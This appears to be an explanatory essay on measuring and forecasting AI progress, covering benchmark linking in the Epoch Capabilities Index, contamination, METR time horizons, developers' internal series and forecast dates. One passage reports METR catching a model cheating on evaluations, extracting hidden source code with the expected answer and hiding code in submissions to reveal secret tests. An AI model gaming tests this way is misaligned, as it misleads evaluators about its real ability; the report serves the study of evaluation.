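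Statisticians can partly repair a broken series by linking, which puts scores from different tests on one scale by means of models that took more than one of them. The best-known example in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a test depends on three numbers:

score = S(a(C − D)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

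C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the slope, which is higher when the test's questions are similarly hard. S is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

Suppose both of two tests have a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0.

1. Model A scores 73 per cent on the first test. Since S(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1.
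2. Model A scores 50 per cent on the second test, so that test's difficulty is also 1.
3. Model B, released later, takes only the second test and scores 73 per cent. Its capability is 1 above the test's difficulty, so C = 2.

Although B never took the first test, we can say it is one unit ahead of A and would have scored about 88 per cent on that test. With enough such links, a chain of tests lets us compare models that have no test in common.

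Real scores never fit the equation exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and a that best fit 1,324 scores, only a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Because the equation gives the same scores if every C and D shifts by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches, they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. According to Epoch AI, the published index rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The index has no maximum, so it can keep rising after every current test is saturated.

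Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing before fitting. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets 25 per cent on average, so a score of 25 per cent counts as 0 and a score of 62.5 per cent counts as 50.

### What linking assumes

The equation assumes that models have only one kind of ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and defend it as the simplest thing to try. The fit is fairly good, and predictions account for 71 per cent of the variation in scores on the average benchmark with more than 25 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models did the reverse. If the only models that link an old coding test to a new one come from a company that specialises in code, their skill at code will make both tests look easier than they are for other models.

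Linking also assumes that a shared model was run with an equally good set-up on each test. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but it takes others from outside leaderboards, and it lists older ones such as MMLU and GSM8K under scores that developers reported. If a model has a good harness on one test and a poor one on the next, the second test looks harder than it is, and every other model that takes it is rated too highly.

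The links also have to be informative. On Tier 4's 41 private problems, with a slope of 1, solving 21 instead of 20 raises the estimate of C by 0.1, while solving 40 instead of 39 raises it by 0.7. Solving all 41 would make the estimate infinite. A nearly saturated test can therefore show that a model is strong but not how strong. At the other extreme, Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new tests, because few models have yet done well on them.

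This may be why the index's intervals extend further above a leading model's estimate than below it. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, with an interval from 150.8 to 161.4, which is wider than the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Differences between two models are probably more certain than this interval suggests, since an error in a test's estimated difficulty shifts the scores of all models that took it in the same direction.

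Epoch AI estimates the whole index together, so old scores change whenever it adds data. Another edition of the index, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, lists the same Gemini model at 154.0. The half-point difference is harmless, but a forecaster should take a whole series from one edition. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes an alternative, ADeLe, in which adding other models doesn't change a model's scores. ADeLe rates the difficulty of each question on fixed scales and uses those ratings to estimate a model's abilities. Only the holder of a private test could rate its questions.

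### How contamination spreads through the scale

Suppose the first test in the worked example is public and Model A had seen some of its questions. Without that help, A would have scored 60 per cent instead of 73, so its true capability is 0.41, since S(0.41) = 0.60. The second test is private, and A's score of 50 per cent there is not inflated. That test's true difficulty is therefore also 0.41, and Model B's true capability is 1.41.

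The fit doesn't account for this and puts B at 2. B has never seen a leaked question, and its only score comes from a private test, yet its estimated capability is 0.59 too high. B's lead over A is still correct because both took the private test. The error appears when we compare B with an older, uncontaminated model that scored 50 per cent on the first test and so has a capability of 0. Real progress was 1.41 units, but the scale shows 2, which is 42 per cent too much. Leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year by Ho and colleagues' estimate, so one inflated score could overstate progress by about a year's worth.

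Several things make the real error smaller. With a slope of 4 instead of 1, the same inflation would move B by only 0.15. If an uncontaminated model had also taken both tests, the estimate would fall between the correct value and the inflated one. The average model in the fit has seven scores, so one inflated score has limited influence, unless the model's training data included several public tests.

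Contamination distorts capability estimates when some models were more exposed to the public test than others, which is likely if some of them are older than the test. If contamination raised every model's result on that test by the same amount on the scale, the fit would give the test a lower difficulty and the capability estimates would not change.

Analysts can look for models that do much better on a public test than their other scores predict, but they can't easily tell whether the cause is heavier training on that kind of task or memorisation of the test. Ho and colleagues read Claude's high results on SWE-bench Verified as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more heavily for code. OpenAI's audit later found that a Claude model could quote parts of that benchmark, so memorisation may explain some of the excess. Epoch AI lists optimisation for particular benchmarks as a limitation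 of the method.

### The Progress Index

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) still described its Intelligence Index as a measure for tracking AI progress. In October, it kept that index as its main measure of the current leaders and added a Progress Index, whose design draws on the ECI and which puts the major language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale, as IT之家 reported. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for its charts over time.

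The Progress Index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The method is closely related to the ECI's equation. The main difference is that the Progress Index uses only Artificial Analysis' own evaluations, which removes much of the variation between testers that affects the ECI. Some variation remains because the company has changed its harnesses and graders over the years. There are also no outside results to dilute a mistake in its procedure. The ECI covers more kinds of test, and Ho and colleagues have published their code, so outsiders can refit it without any benchmark they distrust.

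The Progress Index shows each model at its highest-scoring level of effort. This is sensible for a question about the limits of AI, but recent models offer several levels while those of 2022 had one, so newer models get more chances at a lucky result. Their answers can also cost far more to produce. Part of the rise in scores over time therefore reflects higher spending, which a forecaster interested in affordable AI would want to separate out.

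Private tests now account for most of the weight in the Intelligence Index, but they add little to the early part of a linked scale because few models from 2023 were run on the private tests of 2026. Those models were scored on public tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Linking the two periods therefore depends on models that were run on both old public tests and newer ones, and these are the models most likely to have been trained on the public questions. A tester could strengthen the link by running saved copies of old open-weight models on today's private tests, provided the questions aren't so hard that every old model scores zero.

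## Fitting a trend to private scores

Even when scores from different years are comparable, a forecaster can't just extend a straight line through them. A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, and a point near either end usually represents more progress than a point in the middle. Suppose the best model's capability rises by one unit every year on the logistic scale that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. Its scores over seven years would be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7, although the models improved at a constant rate. A forecaster who looked only at the percentages would report an acceleration in the fourth year and a slowdown in the seventh.

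METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, avoids the ceiling by measuring how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. Most of its tasks are private, and its chart of these time horizons shows what is probably the best-known trend in AI.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has six steps.

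1. METR chooses tasks. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They comprise 66 very short tasks (a set called SWAA), 157 mostly longer ones (HCAST) and five machine-learning research projects (RE-Bench). A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
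3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for a stricter version.
6. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by three doublings a year, the doubling time is four months.

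The curve in step 4 gives the chance of success, p, using the same logistic function S as the Epoch Capabilities Index:

p = S(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the slope, which is higher when success falls off more sharply on longer tasks. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

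For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and β works out at roughly 0.6, so the 80 per cent horizon was about 70 minutes. The curve is shallow, so the model's predicted chance of success is still 40 per cent on a 24-hour task, which is twice h.

A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone, as one of the method's authors explained in a note published by METR (2026). The AI usually finishes much faster than the person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes that person as more like a new hire than an expert who already knows the project. The model's chance of success also varies across tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

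### Estimates and doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated 14 models' horizons. The table shows some of those results, along with the later estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
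| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

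Changing the tasks also changed the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the new doubling time for the whole period uses their old scores. Since 2023, the doubling time is a fifth shorter on the new suite than on the old one. The estimated time horizon fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and considers the new suite better overall. But the choice of tasks alone changed the doubling time by more than a month, and a forecaster who can't read the tasks has little basis for preferring one suite to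 the other.

### METR's private tasks

METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks (one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench projects) with their solutions, and asks developers not to train on them. The other 85 per cent are private. METR tests open-weight models on these tasks only through companies that offer zero data retention, but when it tests closed models, these tasks are in practice semi-private.

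In March 2026, METR (2026) calculated each model's horizon from the private tasks alone to check whether the public tasks had inflated the results. Most models' 50 per cent horizons moved by only 5 to 10 per cent, some up and some down. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five projects, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent. Contamination would produce a jump like this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that, like these, involve making a program faster or more accurate. METR suspects that the result mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the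 measurement. This seems plausible, though outsiders can't check it.

Whatever the cause, five tasks out of 228 changed the leading model's estimate by about three-quarters of a doubling. At METR's recent rates, that is two to three months of progress.

The private tasks aren't fully protected from practice either. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of every task is public, so a developer could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range containing the horizons of the leading 2025 models, so practising a few topics could have raised a model's horizon considerably.

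### How the curve affects the horizon

METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, which penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent further to the right, so the penalty lengthened the model's estimated horizon. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier ones less. The January figures in the tables above do not include this correction. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress.

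Even the corrected curve can lower a model's horizon when the model does better. If METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50 per cent horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could be steeper if it didn't have to account for failures on easy tasks. METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

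Measuring in hours of work doesn't make the units equal either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, rather than assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

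This affects how to interpret the apparent acceleration since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and o1, released that December, reached 40 minutes. Most of that rise falls within the flat stretch, so it may have taken less improvement than it appears to on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they object to treating each doubling as an equal step in ability.

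### Running out of long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. None of its 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

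The next month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these cheating attempts.

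| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about four and a half doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress at METR's recent rates. Under the usual rule, which gives 11.3 hours, the trend would appear to have stalled, since Opus 4.6 had scored 12 hours four months earlier. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a different skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

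By September, METR was relying on a handful of hard tasks for some evaluations. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Evaluators can learn a good deal about how a model works from five demanding tasks, but five are too few to place it precisely on a trend line.

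METR's larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon built from tasks that a program can mark may therefore keep doubling while progress on other kinds of research is slower.

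### What inflation does to a trend

Because the curve is shallow, even slightly inflated scores can raise a model's horizon substantially. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and inflation raises the model's success rate on tasks at its horizon from 50 to 56 per cent, with its odds of success rising by the same proportion on all other tasks. The horizon then becomes 1.5 times as long. If the success rate rises to 60 per cent instead, the horizon nearly doubles.

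To see the effect on the trend, let H be the true horizon, I the factor by which contamination, practice or measurement error inflates it, and M the measured horizon. Then M = I × H, and on a logarithmic scale the two parts add:

log₂ M = log₂ I + log₂ H

If I is constant, every point on the chart moves up by the same distance and the slope doesn't change. If I grows, some of the measured growth comes from rising inflation. Suppose the measured horizon grows eightfold in a year, or three doublings, while I rises from 1 to 1.5. True growth is then 8/1.5 = 5.3 times, or 2.4 doublings.

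| Inflation at the start and end of the year | True growth | Measured doubling time | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 8 times | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 1 and 1.5 | 5.3 times | 4.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 1 and 2 | 4 times | 4.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1.5 and 1 | 12 times | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |

The last row could describe a tester who replaces public questions with private ones. Only the old scores are inflated, so progress looks slower than it was.

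The same rise in inflation distorts the trend less over a longer series. If inflation rose from 1 to 1.5 over three years instead of one, and the measured horizon still doubled every four months, the true doubling time would be 4.3 months.

Errors in METR's human times seem to affect the level of the time horizon trend much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain times and failed human attempts in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time would differ from the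 measured one.

Random errors in METR's estimates of task length may inflate time horizons more as models improve. METR is more likely to have overestimated the times of the tasks with the longest estimates, and only the strongest models' horizons depend much on those tasks. METR's rough correction hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but lowers those of the leading models by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

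The correction makes little difference over a long period. A line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 4.5 months without the correction and 4.8 with it. But a line from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which were released only six months apart, gives 3.4 months without it and 4.9 with it. Each figure is a rough estimate from two models, and the older horizons predate the March correction. They still suggest that forecasters should be wary of an acceleration that rests on the last two or three models.

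Private tasks limit the growing inflation of scores caused by test questions spreading through training data, but they do less about inflation caused by how models are trained. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, and METR's original tasks are all of this kind. Models may therefore be improving faster on METR's tasks than on work in general, even if no task has leaked.

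### Developers' internal series

AI developers can measure progress on work that no outsider sees, using models they haven't released. This makes contamination from published questions a small concern, but the company being measured also chooses the tasks, scores the results and decides what to publish.

Anthropic combines benchmark scores into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who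 used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, a far larger multiple than the 1.9 estimated for the index's growth.

Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that might help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have interpreted it differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam offers two other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress, which are that the company was partly catching up with its rivals and that it was spending more. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending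 and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often agents finish OpenAI researchers' own tasks without help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Length of task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough horizons if each group's typical task lies at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours. The 50 per cent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. They differ because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which makes the curve shallower. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the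 range of the data, but the calculation shows that the same results can suggest rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

Naam estimates that the 80 per cent horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

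Part of the gap probably comes from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. A constant difference of that kind would explain why there is a gap, but not why it is widening. The gap could widen if inflation on METR's side grew, or if OpenAI's researchers changed the kind of work they delegate. In September, OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) noted that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If tasks become harder in ways that their estimated length doesn't capture, success rates will understate progress. METR gives every model in a suite the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's tasks change from month to month in ways outsiders can't see.

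The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that required code for running finished models. Even if agents got no better at any of these, the overall rate would rise if researchers delegated more monitoring. Outsiders would need the mix of tasks for each month to separate this effect from improvement in the agents.

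OpenAI also has a combined index, partly based on tests it developed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that this index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but the periods and benchmarks differ, so the 2.4-point gap isn't evidence of an acceleration.

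OpenAI's most secret series tracks log-perplexity instead of answers to questions. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values on OpenAI's held-out data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt log-perplexity as a common measure, though he acknowledged that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value.

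Outsiders can't check what the held-out text contains or whether any of it also appeared in training. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits there is little held-out text, and that scores depend on how text is divided into tokens. OpenAI changed how it does this between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for the change.

Log-perplexity also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although they were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A forecaster who had only OpenAI's log-perplexity series would have concluded that its models had barely improved.

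## From a trend to a forecast date

A doubling time gives a rate of progress but not a date. To get a date, a forecaster chooses a score that would mean the capability had arrived, extends the trend until it reaches that score, and adds time for whatever the test leaves out. Keeping the questions secret can make the scores used in this calculation more reliable, but each step depends on an assumption that the scores can't confirm.

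### Thresholds, trends and allowances

Choosing a threshold assumes that some score corresponds to the capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, tries to predict when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. An AI might complete year-long projects that software can grade and still be bad at working out what customers want.

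The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about ten times as long at 50 per cent success as at 80 per cent, so requiring 80 per cent instead of 50 has about the same effect on the forecast date as making the task ten times longer.

Extending the trend assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a text on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism" and cites a joke graph in *The Economist* that predicted when the first 14-bladed razor would arrive. The AI Futures Project's best guess, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Both can be right, since a trend may continue for years and then stop without warning. With a causal account, a forecaster at least knows what to watch.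 In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd named four drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and predicted that all four would keep working through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd writes that they had done so up to October 2026, though progress was faster than he had expected.

The trend may also bend upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A straight line through the full history of those measures would probably give too late a date, while a line through only the recent years would be reliable only if the faster pace lasts.

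A forecaster who adds time for what the test omits assumes that the omission can be expressed as a delay, but estimates of that delay vary widely. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50 per cent horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite, but only a third to a half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. If horizons double every four months, AIs would reach a given horizon on typical company work four to six months later than METR's trend implies, and on easily checked work 17 months earlier. Naam's estimate for OpenAI, a 33-fold gap at 80 per cent success, would add 20 months instead of four to six.

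### A worked example

Suppose the best model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, about the most that METR's current suite can measure, and the target is 167 hours, or about one working month. The target is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings, and the measured horizon doubles every four months.

| Assumption | True horizon now | True doubling time | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurements are right | 16 hours | 4.0 months | 13.5 months |
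| Inflation has been constant at 1.5 | 10.7 hours | 4.0 months | 15.9 months |
| Inflation grew from 1 to 1.5 over the past year | 10.7 hours | 5.0 months | 19.7 months |
| Inflation grew from 1 to 2 over the past year | 8 hours | 6.0 months | 26.3 months |
| The measurements are right but the target is ten times longer | 16 hours | 4.0 months | 26.8 months |

If the 16-hour figure dates from April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview came out, the first three rows give May, August and November 2027, and the last gives mid-2028.

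Constant inflation of 1.5 delays the forecast date by just over two months. Growing inflation delays it much more because the model is further from the target than it looks and approaching it more slowly. If inflation doubled in a year, the delay would be almost as long as the 13.3 months added by a tenfold higher threshold. If inflation took three years to grow from 1 to 1.5, the wait would be 17 months instead of 19.7.

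The choice of period matters about as much. At METR's doubling times on its new suite, the one-month target is 10 months away if the trend starts in 2024, 15 if it starts in 2023 and 22 if it starts in 2019. A perfectly private test would stop leaked questions from inflating scores, but the forecaster would still have to choose a period and a threshold.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

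In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had released its new suite and tested more models, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

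A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes of estimate. Growing from 70 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6, to three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.3 doublings. That is 68 months at the old doubling time and 49 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one working year reduces the 49 months to 43. The faster doubling time brings the date forward by about a year and a half, and the lower threshold by about six months more. Forty-three months from February 2026 is September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's actual median, presumably because his model allows growth to speed up.

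Opus 4.6 affected the forecast in two ways. Its measured horizon supported the faster trend, and Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because of his impression of the model. Both may be good reasons to change a date, but a reader who sees only the new median may think the data account for the whole change.

By August, the project had added two other methods. Lifland and colleagues prefer one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and d the doubling time, the wait is

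d × log₂( (U − 1) / (u − 1) )

Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Raising U to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds less than four months. The date is therefore less sensitive to the threshold, U, than a date forecast from time horizons, but it is very sensitive to today's uplift, u, and estimates of u differ.

| Uplift today | Where the estimate comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
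|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.6 | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | 25 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, about their own work | 13 |

METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The Anthropic figure comes from an informal survey and is probably too high. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain in labour productivity was 1.6, rather than the survey's 4.

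The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first number is a median among some of the heaviest users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. Some of the rise may come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently.

The third method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and guessed what that revenue would be once an Automated Coder existed. It acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

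All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three and they feed into one model of how fast AI improves. The project says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may have favoured their existing views without noticing. After adjusting for what the model omits, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's 80 per cent interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

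The project revised its forecast again in November, this time because of METR's investigation at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The update calculates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

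All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone differs from the Automated Coder, so the new dates don't continue the earlier series. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Simple extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

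These forecasts rely heavily on one private series of scores. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI's share stayed at 80 per cent, AI would have made progress only 1.24 times as fast, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected for the year.

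Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from narrowing that range. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the project's update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

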